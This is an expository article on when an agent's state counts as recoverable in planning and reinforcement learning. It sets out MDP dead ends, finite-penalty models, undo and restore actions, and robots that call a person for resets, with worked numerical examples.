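# Whether recoverability should count outside help such as rollbacks, undo and human intervention

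## What it means for a state to be recoverable, and recoverable by whom

A state is recoverable if an agent can still reach its goal from it after something has gone wrong. The agent may be a planning program, a robot, or a language model that uses software tools. Many errors that the agent cannot repair itself still do no lasting harm, because someone kept a backup or steps in. Researchers differ on whether such errors count as recoverable, mostly by adopting different definitions rather than by arguing openly. The choice of definition determines which mistakes count as fatal in a formal model and affects how autonomous the agent appears.

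A coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs, has to make a program pass its tests. While tidying up, it deletes a folder of laboratory measurements that the tests read. It cannot rebuild the folder, because the measurements came from an instrument and cannot be regenerated by programming. But the project has a version-control system, which keeps earlier copies of files, and a revert command might restore the folder. If that fails, a colleague may have a copy on a laptop. Is the agent at a dead end?

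Even the revert depends on someone having saved the work earlier. According to the documentation of Git, a widely used version-control program, users can almost always recover committed work (work deliberately saved to the project's history), but they will probably never recover uncommitted work once it is lost.

### Goals, policies and dead ends

Planning theory defines a dead end precisely, using the terms state, action, policy and goal. A state is everything about the agent's situation that affects what can happen next. The action set is the list of things a formal model allows the agent to do to change the state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The goal is the set of states that count as success, here the states in which the program passes its tests. An action may not have its intended effect, so the model gives the probability that it leads to each possible next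 state.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, build their definition from chances of success. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model with states, actions and probabilities of the kind just described.) Fix a policy π, start it in state s, and write P(s, π) for the probability that the agent ever reaches the goal. Then let π range over every policy that the action set permits:

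P*(s) = the maximum of P(s, π) over all policies π

A dead end is a state with P*(s) = 0, meaning that no policy has any chance of reaching the goal from it. A state is recoverable when it is not a dead end.

Under this definition, a state is recoverable even if the best policy succeeds from it only one time in a thousand. The definition also uses the best policy that exists, which may not be the one the agent follows. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) has separate terms for states that are dead ends under one policy and states that are dead ends under every policy. A coding agent that never looks at the version history is in the first kind of dead end when a revert would work, because it fails even though P* is high. A failed run therefore does not prove that the agent had reached an unrecoverable state.

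The same state can be recoverable for one goal and unrecoverable for another. If the tests check only that the program can read a file in the right format, the agent can write a substitute for a lost file and carry on, but no substitute will work if the task is to analyse the measurements in the original.

A related idea is reversibility. An action is reversible when later actions can undo its effects. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), the general notion depends on the available actions and states rather than on a particular task. Reversibility is also more demanding than recoverability. An agent that could have reached its goal before an error, and can undo the error, can still reach the goal by undoing it and starting again. But an agent can sometimes reach its goal without being able to undo the error. For example,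 a coding agent that sends an email by mistake cannot unsend it, but may still get the program to pass its tests.

### Why an added action cannot create a dead end

Suppose the model at first allows the coding agent only its ordinary task actions of reading, writing and running files (set A). No sequence of these actions brings the measurements back, so P* is 0. Now add the revert command to get set B. If the last commit contains the folder, and the agent is sure to finish once it has the folder, P* rises to 1, even though the damage is the same.

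The movement can only go in this direction. Every policy that draws on A alone is still available under B, and it does exactly as well there, because the new actions sit unused. The best policy under B is therefore at least as good as the best policy under A:

P*(s; A) ≤ P*(s; B) whenever B contains A

If the right-hand side is 0, so is the left-hand side. Every dead end under B is also a dead end under A, so moving from A to B can remove dead ends but cannot add any. A modeller may therefore be able to reduce the number of dead ends simply by lengthening the list.

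This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the list. Suppose the agent can send the colleague one request, and the colleague answers in time with probability 0.7. If the colleague answers in time and the folder is on the laptop, the colleague hands it over. The entries give P* just after the deletion.

| Where a copy of the folder survives | Ordinary actions only | Revert command added | Request to the colleague added as well |
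|---|---|---|---|
| In the last commit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only on the colleague's laptop | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows describe different states, even though the agent sees the same files in each. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) that the modeller decides how much detail a state includes. Usually, it must include enough to predict what comes next. A model that leaves out the commit history and the laptop treats a trivial mishap and a permanent loss as the same state.

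The inequality holds for the best policy, but a real agent may do worse with more options. A revert overwrites files, so an agent that uses it carelessly can destroy uncommitted work. In this way, a new action can let the agent reach dead ends that it could not reach before, even though it turns no recoverable state into a dead end. The inequality also assumes that the new actions leave the old ones unchanged. A colleague who gains the power to restore the folder may also gain the power to halt the agent, which changes where the old actions lead and can lower P*.

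### Who starts the repair

Outside help means any repair that does not come from the agent's ordinary task actions. For the formal model, the important difference between kinds of outside help is who starts the repair.

Sometimes the agent itself can restore an earlier state with a command, such as a revert, an undo, or the restoration of a snapshot (a saved copy of a system's state). These commands fit easily into an action set, since the agent calls the command and a machine does the rest. If such a command makes the goal reachable when ordinary actions did not, the state is *recoverable with tools*. The distinction between ordinary actions and repair tools is partly a convention, since a version-control command is about as routine for a coding agent as saving a file.

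The agent can also ask a person for help. Asking belongs in the agent's action set, but what happens next depends on the person's response. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) models this by giving the robot two options, to ask or not to ask, and including a separate term for possible human intervention that helps determine the next state. *Asking Human Help in Contingent Planning* (Andrés Franch, 2017) gives the example of a robot locked in an aisle that asks someone to open the door.

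Human help is not always available. Rosenthal and Veloso, in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, consider robots that need a person at a particular spot, to press an elevator button or make coffee in the kitchen. They argue that a robot that finds nobody there should go to the offices and fetch someone. Andrés Franch (2018), in *Human-Help in Automated Planning Under Uncertainty*, notes that even a person who is present may ignore the request or take an unpredictable amount of time over it. The model therefore treats a request as an action with an uncertain outcome, like the 0.7 in the table. A state is *recoverable alone* when the agent's ordinary task actions are enough to reach the goal. It is *recoverable with people* when the goal becomes reachable only if a person repairs something, grants something such as a permission, or takes over.

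A colleague may also notice that the project folder is missing and put it back without being asked. No policy can choose this event, so it belongs in the environment, not the action set. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks call such events exogenous events, which change the state much as actions do but are outside the decision maker's control. One of their examples is the act of another agent. In their illustration, a robot moves around an office while mail arrives in the mailroom with probability 0.2 at each step, wherever the robot is. The modeller can include this probability in those attached to the robot's own movements, and can treat a colleague who looks in from time to time in the same way.

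If the transition probabilities include what people do, a state can count as recoverable even when the agent does nothing. Suppose the colleague has a 1 percent chance of noticing the loss in any given hour. An agent that only waits gets the folder back within 100 hours with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, and with no deadline the probability approaches 1. The state is then no longer a dead end, even though nothing was added to the action set. Anyone who wants to know what the agent can do alone has to remove people from the transition probabilities as well as from the action set.

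A change in the surroundings can make a state recoverable, just as a person's help can. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table and made it progressively easier to push them off the edge. Without resets (interventions that return the environment to a starting state), the share of runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 0.10 to 0.95. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, the share was zero, even though objects left the table as often as before and the arm had no new actions.

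### Three answers

One answer is to count only what the agent can do alone. Shaik and Venkataraman come close to this, calling a state irrecoverable when no sequence of admissible actions leads back to the starting conditions. Their simulator can save any state and restore it exactly, and their test for recoverability relies on this. But restoring a saved state is not one of the robot's admissible actions, so a state with an object on the floor still counts as irrecoverable.

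The best reason for this strictness is that small risks accumulate. If an unattended agent has a constant risk ε at each step of entering a state it cannot leave, its chance of having avoided such states after t steps is (1 − ε)^t. With a risk of one in a thousand, that chance is about 37 percent after 1,000 steps and under 1 percent after 5,000. Resets limit this accumulation, so a definition that implicitly relies on them would hide the weakness that matters when the agent runs unattended.

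Recovering "alone" can still mean different things. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents working on websites and desktop applications, defines self-recovery as resolving an error "without additional external assistance". By that definition, the agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors. This includes cases where the agent itself effectively rolled back to an earlier state. A stricter definition would exclude the use of undo and might produce a smaller number.

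A second answer is that a state is recoverable if anything can repair it. The owner of the measurements has good reason to prefer this answer, because the owner wants to know whether they are permanently lost. If a backup exists and someone will restore it, the loss is temporary, and it matters little to the owner who restores it. On this view, recoverability is a property of the agent, backups and staff together. An agent with good backups can then take risks that would be reckless without them.

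Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, also treat recoverability as a property of the system, but they require more than a surviving copy. In their example, an agent saves an approved version of a document and later saves a newer version that fails a check. The computer can restore either version perfectly, but the agent should resume only from the approved one, and only if the approval still holds. They require the system to select a starting point that the evidence supports and a recovery action that the rules permit, or else to stop. Anyone who counts all possible repairs must therefore also ask whether anyone is permitted to carry them out.

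A more serious problem with counting all outside help is that almost every state becomes recoverable. A state is a dead end only if its probability of recovery is exactly zero, and once the model includes unrequested rescues, almost any damage short of physical destruction has some small chance of repair. The word "recoverable" then no longer distinguishes a slip from a disaster.

The remaining answer is to count help but record its source and cost. The best reason for doing so is that a person deciding whether to trust the agent most needs these details, which a bare yes or no leaves out. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) include cost in reversibility by asking whether an agent can undo an action within a budget k. Their example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10.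 Adding an item to the cart takes one step to undo, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. Once the agent has placed an order, getting back to a full cart costs 3 if the item hasn't shipped, because the agent must cancel, search again and add the item again. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it before searching and adding it again, which costs 12.

Even the figure of 12 holds only if the item is still in stock when the agent tries to add it. If it has sold out, the agent has to search again, and this can happen any number of times, so the worst case has no upper limit. A yes-or-no test of recoverability puts the cart and the order in the same class. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may need human approval before taking an action if there is no acceptable limit on the effort needed to undo it.

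Other definitions include the cost of recovery. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation is prohibitively expensive. A compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund. This definition is convenient, but it makes the label depend on the budget, so a rich company and a poor one may classify the same action differently. Recording the cost separately avoids this problem.

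Counting outside help requires knowing how difficult it is to get, which is hardest to estimate for human help. Andrés Franch observes that people's willingness to help a robot varies with many things that are hard to measure. Someone who is usually eager may refuse because of an important event that the robot has no information about.

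## Planning theory: how one added action changes the set of dead ends

A planning model can represent help as an action with a cost. Kolobov and colleagues used such an action for a different purpose, to make standard algorithms work on problems that contain dead ends. Adding it removes every dead end, whether or not anyone repairs anything.

### Shortest paths with a chance of failure

Their starting point is the stochastic shortest path problem, which resembles finding the cheapest route on a map where a road may lead somewhere other than intended. It adds a cost C(s, a) for each action to the model described earlier, and costs stop once the agent reaches the goal. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The task is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost. If J*(s) stands for that lowest cost from state s, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

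J*(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J*(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. A state's cost is the cost of the best next action plus the average cost of whatever follows. Value iteration, the basic algorithm, starts with a guess at every state's cost and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

Two conditions guarantee that they do. First, at least one policy must reach the goal with probability 1 from every state. Such a policy is called proper, and requiring one rules out dead ends. Second, every policy that is not proper must have infinite expected cost from any state where it can fail to reach the goal, so that an agent cannot lower its total cost by wandering forever. If a problem does contain a dead end, such as a state whose only action costs 1 and leads back to the same state, value iteration adds 1 to its estimate for that state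 on every pass and never finishes.

Kolobov and colleagues relax the first condition in stages. Dead ends are avoidable if some policy reaches the goal with certainty from a known starting state, as when a wide path runs beside a cliff. Avoidable dead ends do little harm, because search algorithms that explore outward from the start keep raising the estimated cost of a dead end and drop it from the plan. Dead ends are unavoidable if every policy has some chance of ending in one. Every policy then has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to choose between them.

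The paper has two models for the unavoidable case. The first puts a finite penalty D on failure. In the paper's example, someone remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there. A regular airline is much cheaper, but they would miss the concert if they missed a connection. Missing it costs only the price of the ticket, so the airline is the sensible choice.

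The second model makes the penalty infinite, as it would be for Everest climbers who consider death worse than any finite cost. It ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and breaks ties by their cost in the runs that succeed. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposed the same ranking under weaker assumptions. In one of its examples, minimising ordinary expected cost selects a policy that reaches the goal 5 percent of the time over one that reaches it 95 percent of the time, because the riskier policy's first action has a cost of −1 and the safer policy's has a cost of 1.

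### A price on failure

In their finite-penalty model, Kolobov and colleagues let the agent stop, at a penalty of D, in any state where continuing would have an expected cost of D or more. They point out that if the model only charged D on entry to a dead end, a state with some chance of success could cost more than a state with none. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which is more than D however large D is.

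The penalty is now an option that is open everywhere, and their Theorem 3 follows almost immediately: finite-penalty problems and ordinary stochastic shortest path problems are the same class. To turn a finite-penalty problem into an ordinary one, add a single action, a′, to the action set. The agent can take a′ in any state. It costs D and leads to a goal state with probability 1. A policy that always takes a′ reaches the goal from everywhere, so a proper policy exists. Paying D to stop costs the same as paying D to jump to the goal, so the same policies are optimal in both problems. For the converse, the proof chooses D from the optimal costs of the ordinary problem, so that paying never improves on them. (This is no use in practice, since it requires solving the problem first.)

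The Bellman equation needs only one extra term:

J(s) = min { D, min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }

The estimate for the looping dead end now climbs to D and stays there.

In the enlarged problem, a′ reaches the goal with certainty from every state, so P* is 1 everywhere and, by definition, no dead ends remain. Even a state in which an aircraft has crashed in a storm is formally one action from the goal.

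### What the payment buys

Kolobov and colleagues intend a′ to represent giving up. The agent incurs a cost of D and the process stops, with the goal serving only as a convenient place to stop. But the model would represent a rescue service that charges D to put everything right and complete the job, or a person who takes over and finishes the task at a cost of D, as exactly the same action. For the coding agent that deleted the folder of measurements, D could be the value of an abandoned project or the price of a colleague's working week. The optimal policies are identical in both cases, although the project's owner would care a great deal which it was.

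The paper's three-state example illustrates this, though the paper uses it to make a different point. From the starting state, a risky action costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. A safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one. An algorithm that minimises expected cost may therefore return either, although without a′ the risky action reaches the goal only half the time and the safe one always does. If the 4 is the cost of a rescue that completes the task, treating the two actions as equal is correct, because both reach the goal at an average cost of 3. If the 4 is only a penalty for failure, the risky action still leaves the task unfinished half the time.

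A modeller can avoid the confusion by having the give-up action lead to a separate state, "stopped", which is outside the goal set but where no further costs accrue. The optimal costs stay the same, and dead ends can again be identified as states from which the agent can stop but never reach the goal. Rescue and takeover can still lead to the goal, preferably as separately named actions.

In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016) look for plans that undo a given action whatever the circumstances were when the agent took it. If no plan covers every circumstance, they add a give-up action that achieves the goal at once for a cost C. They prove that if C is large enough and costs are averaged across branches, an optimal plan gives up only where success is impossible. The branches that end in giving up then identify the circumstances in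 which nothing can undo the action. In practice, large values of C made the search infeasible, and with C = 3 most of the plans they found worked in one of two cases and gave up in the other.

### Raising the penalty

In the three-state example, the optimal choice depends on the size of D. Below 2, it is to take the penalty immediately without trying to reach the goal. Between 2 and 4, it is the risky action, and above 4, the safe one. According to Theorem 7, which generalises the last case, every problem of this kind has a threshold for D above which the finite-penalty and infinite-penalty models have the same optimal policies. This is because a policy that reaches the goal with probability P incurs an average penalty of (1 − P)D. As D grows, any policy with less than the highest possible P eventually becomes worse than the safest ones.

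This argument is sound for the goal probability but not for the tie-break. Suppose two routes each succeed half the time. The first costs 1 up to the dangerous point and 4 after it, and the second costs 3 before and 1 after. A successful run costs 5 on the first route and 4 on the second, so the infinite-penalty model selects the second. The finite-penalty model also counts the cost of failed runs. Before the penalty, the expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 for the first route and 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 for the second. The penalty adds D/2 to both, so this model selects the first route however large D is. The theorem as stated is therefore slightly too strong, because the two models agree on goal probability but can choose different routes when it is tied. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, later studied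 a criterion that puts goal probability first and then counts the cost of all runs, including failures.

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty D, but find that a good value is usually easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 produced policies that were optimal under both models. Solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster, and raising the penalty to 500 million changed the solution time by no more than a factor of 1.5.

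A more recent paper, *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026), shows a problem with penalties. In its example, a safe route always succeeds and costs 20. A risky route succeeds with probability 0.4, costing 25 when it succeeds and 5 when it fails. With a penalty of 10 for failure, the risky route has an expected cost of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19. A planner that minimises expected cost therefore chooses the risky route, even though it is less likely to succeed and costs more when it does, because a failure costs only 15 including the penalty.

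Roche and colleagues call this a failure-seeking bias, but it is a bias only if the planner gets nothing in return for the 10. If a recovery crew will finish the job for 10, the risky route saves 1, and the planner is right to choose it.

To address this, they let the operator set a minimum probability of success and then minimise the cost of the successful runs. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* also caps the probability of failure, because the relationship between the penalty and the failure rate is unclear. Roche and colleagues found evidence of this when they simulated a vehicle crossing a grid on which its tires could go flat, combining a penalty with a minimum success probability. With a penalty of 100, the vehicle always reached the goal, whatever minimum they set. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded about 94 percent of the time even when the minimum was only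 15 percent.

The remedy makes the model larger because the state has to include a running total of the agent's cost. Roche and colleagues prove that the best action can depend on this total. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* reports that optimal policies also depend on more than the current state under a criterion that weighs cost against goal probability.

### Restoring instead of giving up

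Unlike a′, a restore command takes the agent back to an earlier state, from which the agent still has to do the work. Robot-learning researchers use resets in much the same way. The following example and its numbers are invented.

An agent starts in a working state W and can choose between two actions. "Fast" costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.9; otherwise it leads to a broken state B. "Careful" costs 3 and always reaches the goal. B has no exit, so it is a dead end, though the agent can avoid it by choosing "Careful". If we add a restore action that leads from B back to W at cost R, B is no longer a dead end, because the agent can restore W and then choose "Careful".

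Let V be the expected cost of always choosing fast. The agent pays 1, and one time in ten it also pays R and starts again:

V = 1 + 0.1(R + V), so V = (1 + 0.1R) / 0.9

With R = 5, this expected cost is 1.67, well below careful's cost of 3. The two costs are equal at R = 17. The agent may have to restore more than once, but the chance of n failures in a row is 0.1^n, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. The last column of the table shows which option a planner selects if it maximizes goal probability first and then minimizes cost. Expected cost is infinite if a run can end in a dead end and no penalty caps the cost.

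| Restore action | Dead ends | Goal probability of always choosing fast | Expected cost of always choosing fast | Selected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 0.9 | Infinite | Careful |
| Always works, R = 5 | None | 1 | 1.67 | Fast |
| Always works, R = 17 | None | 1 | 3 | Either |
| Works 80% of the time, failure is final | B after a failed restore | 0.978 | Infinite | Careful |

The restore changes what the agent should do before anything has gone wrong. Without it, the planner selects the careful action and the agent never enters B. With a restore that is reliable and takes little effort, the planner selects the fast action, and one attempt in ten breaks something. There are then fewer dead ends and more errors, and the agent is better off.

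The example also shows why expected cost alone cannot distinguish repair from abandonment. With R = 5, the expected cost from B is 5 for the restore plus 1.67 to finish, or 6.67 in total. If the restore is replaced with a give-up action that has a cost of 6.67, Fast still has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 6.67 = 1.67, but a tenth of runs now end without the work done.

In the last row of the table, a failed restore destroys the snapshot, so the agent cannot try again. If the agent always chooses fast, its probability P of reaching the goal satisfies P = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × P, which gives 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978. Careful still reaches the goal with certainty, so a planner that puts goal probability first returns to it, giving up a large saving to avoid a failure rate of about 2 percent. With R = 5, fast has an expected cost of (1.5 + 0.02D)/0.92, so a finite-penalty planner still chooses it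 unless D exceeds 63.

### What the state has to record

"Works 80 percent of the time" can mean several things. If the agent can retry a failed restore, and each try has a fresh 80 percent chance, the restore eventually succeeds and fast reaches the goal with probability 1. If instead the snapshot has an 80 percent chance of being good from the start and never changes, retrying doesn't help, and always choosing fast reaches the goal with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. A model with only the states W and B cannot represent these differences, because neither state records whether the snapshot is good.

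The state therefore has to record which snapshots exist, what they contain and whether they are intact, as well as the condition of the working files. This can make a model much larger. Suppose the files can be in 1,000 different conditions and there is room for one snapshot, which may be missing, corrupted or a copy of the files in any of those conditions. The model needs 1,000 × 1,002 states, about a million. With room for two snapshots, it needs about a billion. A modeller can often use far fewer states, for instance by recording only whether the latest snapshot is usable.

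With the larger state, the model can also include the action that creates the snapshot. Adding a save command to the action set doesn't help an agent in B, which has already broken its files, but it can help an agent in W. With R = 5, fast costs 1.67 if there is a snapshot, compared with 3 for careful, so making a snapshot is worthwhile at a cost of up to 1.33.

Often the agent does not know whether its snapshot is good. Testing the snapshot is then a useful action, even though it changes no files. Suppose the chance that the snapshot is good is 0.8, and the agent chooses fast if the test passes and careful if it fails. The agent then always reaches the goal, at an average cost of 0.8 × 1.67 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.93 plus the cost of the test. This beats choosing careful every time if the test costs less than about 1.07.

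### Research on undoing actions

Planning researchers have also studied dead ends by asking which actions an agent can undo. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) observe in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* that the answer helps to determine whether a planning task has dead ends. Daum and colleagues write that only actions the agent cannot undo may lead to dead ends.

Undoing an action may take several steps. In one of their examples, an aircraft undoes a flight by refuelling, flying back and refuelling again. In another, to undo switching off an instrument on a satellite, the agent must switch it back on, turn the satellite towards a calibration target and recalibrate the instrument. The route to the target depends on where the satellite was pointing.

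A restore command can replace all these separate undo plans. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* defines an action as uniformly reversible over a set of states if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it from every state in the set. Any action that changes only the working files is uniformly reversible over the set of states in which those files match an intact snapshot, because "restore" undoes it from each of them. This set excludes states in which the agent has done useful work since the last save. Restoring after a mistake in one of those states would undo the useful work too.

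Exact undoing is also more than an agent usually needs. Daum and colleagues define an action as rectifiable if the agent can always get back to a state at least as good as the one before. Their example is rewinding a film. The agent cannot undo this exactly, because no action makes the statement "the film has been rewound" false again. But the only thing lost by rewinding is the counter's zero reading, which the agent can restore by resetting the counter.

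The result of such a check depends on what the state includes, as with snapshots. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) presents a tool for administrators of cloud computers, who can lose all the data on a virtual disk by deleting it by mistake. The tool checks which operations an administrator can undo, warns before an irreversible one and plans the steps for undoing the others. Daum and colleagues describe a false alarm from the tool. An administrator can undo starting a stopped virtual machine, but only because a stopped machine has no network address attached to it. When the model left out that fact, the tool's check included impossible situations and classified the operation as irreversible.

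### Dead ends that survive a restore action

If a restore is the only way out of a broken state B, and a failed restore is final, then the best chance of reaching the goal from B is the chance that the restore works times the best chance of reaching the goal from the restored state. B is still a dead end if either chance is zero.

The first is zero when the snapshot is missing or unreadable. The agent may have deleted it in the same operation that did the damage, or nobody may have made one. The second can be zero even when the restore runs perfectly, for example if the latest snapshot dates from after the damage and so contains the corrupted files. An older snapshot might help, so keeping several can remove dead ends that a single, frequently updated one would leave.

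A restore also does not help when the goal forbids something that has already happened. Suppose the coding agent must get its program working without ever publishing the laboratory measurements, but it has already published them. Restoring every file would still not meet the goal. The same applies to messages and payments that have left the system. Formally, the state must include a marker for "published" that no action can clear. The definition of rectifiable does not cover such goals, because it applies only when neither the goal nor any action requires a statement to be false. Deadlines have a similar effect, since a restore that takes two hours does not help when the work is due in one.

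If recovery depends on a person, that person has to be reachable. When an agent breaks its own network connection, a colleague who is willing to fix the problem may never receive the request. If nobody will notice the problem unprompted either, the state is a dead end. A model can easily miss this by making "call a person" available in every state, as Theorem 3 does with a′, because that amounts to assuming that no error can break the connection. A more accurate model allows the call only in states where the connection still works.

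## Learning agents that can call a person: resets after a mistake, advice before it

A planner starts with a model of its problem, so it can work out where the dead ends are before it acts. A learning agent has no such model. It adjusts its policy by trying actions and observing the results, so it may discover a dead end only by entering one. A person can help after a mistake by putting things back, or before it by showing the agent what to do, but only putting things back changes which states are dead ends.

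### Why robots need resets

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards. Most algorithms work in episodes, in which the agent attempts the task for a few hundred steps and the environment then returns to a starting state for the next attempt. A simulator does this instantly. With a real robot, a person often has to put the objects back by hand, and data collection stops until they do, as Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues point out in *Leave no Trace* (2017).

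A reset can rescue a stuck robot, but it also lets a robot that is not stuck practise again. Eysenbach and colleagues show why agents need this practice, using a simulated task where an agent must catch a hanging ball in a cup. No mistake in this task is permanent, but an agent trained without resets never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup, because once the ball was in the cup, the agent earned the highest reward by leaving it there. A count of resets can therefore overstate how many errors an agent could not repair.

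Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, build resets into the transition probabilities. At each step, the environment follows its ordinary dynamics p with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it jumps to a starting state drawn from a distribution ρ:

p̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(s′ | s, a) + ε ρ(s′)

Ordinary training has a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, so ε lies between 0.001 and 0.01. These unrequested resets can remove dead ends, like the colleague who might notice a missing folder. If the agent has any chance of reaching the goal from a starting state before the next reset, P* is 1 in every state, and an object on the floor only causes a delay of 1/ε steps on average.

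### A policy for getting back

Eysenbach and colleagues try to reduce the number of manual resets by training two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return the environment to its starting state. Before the agent takes the forward policy's proposed action, the algorithm estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the reward for resetting is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate is the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent skips the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.

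The agent still gets stuck sometimes, especially early in training, when its estimates are poor. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the algorithm treats the state as irreversible and requests a manual reset. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. The reset policy will always fail from a truly irreversible state, but it may also fail from a state that a better policy could escape.

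In pusher, one of their simulated tasks, an arm pushes a puck to a target and can knock it out of the workspace. The method eventually earned the same reward as standard training while using half as many manual resets. Standard training resets after every episode. A stricter abort threshold cut manual resets by 33 percent with almost no loss of reward. When the agent was allowed one attempt before calling a person, it used 64 percent fewer manual resets than standard training would have. Allowing four attempts cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5, but reward fell by almost a quarter.

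Patience wastes time when a robot really is stuck, because it learns nothing while it keeps trying. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that N should depend on how burdensome a manual reset is. Their experiments, all in simulation, treated every manual reset as equally bad, though they acknowledge that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. The two mistakes also differ in that a person can return the block but can only replace the glass.

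### When resets are rare

Sharma and colleagues built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated tasks, to test how such methods cope with few resets. The environment reset every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task, which they equate with a visit from a person every few hours or days. A baseline's environment reset every 200 to 1,000 steps. The table shows how well the final policies did from a fresh start. The first three tasks have a maximum score of 1, and the others have no fixed maximum.

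| Task | Best method with rare resets | Baseline with frequent resets |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug around a table | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Closing a door | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Operating kitchen appliances | −2,639 | 1,204 |
| Picking up a light bulb | 729 | 2,029 |
| Walking to targets in a pen | −186 | −42 |

On the peg and kitchen tasks, the methods made essentially no progress. (The paper's text reports that one method beat the baseline at walking, but its results table shows the baseline ahead.) Sharma and colleagues suggest that frequent resets keep an agent near the start and the goal, where it gets useful practice. Without them, the walking robot wandered far from its targets, and the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to go into.

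One advantage of rare resets was that the trained policies coped better with unusual starting positions. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from such positions, the performance of the policy trained with frequent resets fell by 37.4 percent. The performance of two policies trained with rare resets fell by 2 and 14.3 percent, probably because they had already had to work from many awkward positions during training.

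The six tasks use scheduled resets, but an appendix to the paper adds an action that calls for help. The agent starts with a budget for interventions, and each call uses an amount that may depend on the state and the kind of help. Training ends when the budget runs out, so the state has to include the remaining budget. A mug on the floor is recoverable only while the agent has enough budget left to call a person.

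According to a footnote, the agent can call for help only in the training environment. The same fallen mug can therefore be recoverable during training but not after deployment.

### Deciding that the robot is stuck

A robot that gets help only on a schedule may wait thousands of steps for help it needs now, and a person who watches it constantly saves no time. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method that learns when to ask. The agent can choose a reset action, which calls a person to restore a starting state.

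Xie and colleagues leave this action out of their definition of reversibility, much as Shaik and Venkataraman leave out their simulator's ability to restore a saved state. They call a state reversible if it is in the same connected component as the starting states, meaning the agent can travel both ways between them by its own actions. A state outside that component counts as irreversible even though one call to a person would fix it.

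The agent does not know in advance which states are irreversible, so it needs someone to label examples. Labelling every state would take too long, but most labels are unnecessary because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. Each run therefore has at most one point where it passes from reversible to irreversible, and a binary search can find it. The person labels the middle state of the run. If that state is reversible, any crossing comes later, and if not, it came earlier, so each label halves the stretch left to search. A run of 100,000 steps needs about 17 labels. The search would fail if a passer-by had put a fallen object back partway through the run, because reversible states would then follow irreversible ones.

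PAINT uses these labels to train a classifier that estimates whether a state is reversible. The agent asks for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. PAINT also gives actions that lead to irreversible states a reward below the task's minimum, so the agent learns to avoid those states as well as recognise them.

Researchers usually measure how quickly an agent learns per step of experience. Xie and colleagues measure how quickly it learns per intervention. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π from a starting state, π* is the best policy and π_k is the agent's policy after k interventions, their measure is:

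I = Σ over k of [ J(π*) − J(π_k) ]

Each term measures how far the agent still falls short after k interventions, so lower values are better, although Xie and colleagues call the measure intervention-efficiency. An agent gets a good value if it needs little help before it performs well. Never asking for help does not by itself earn a good value. A competing method with no rule for requesting help had only ten interventions, all scheduled, and hardly learned the task.

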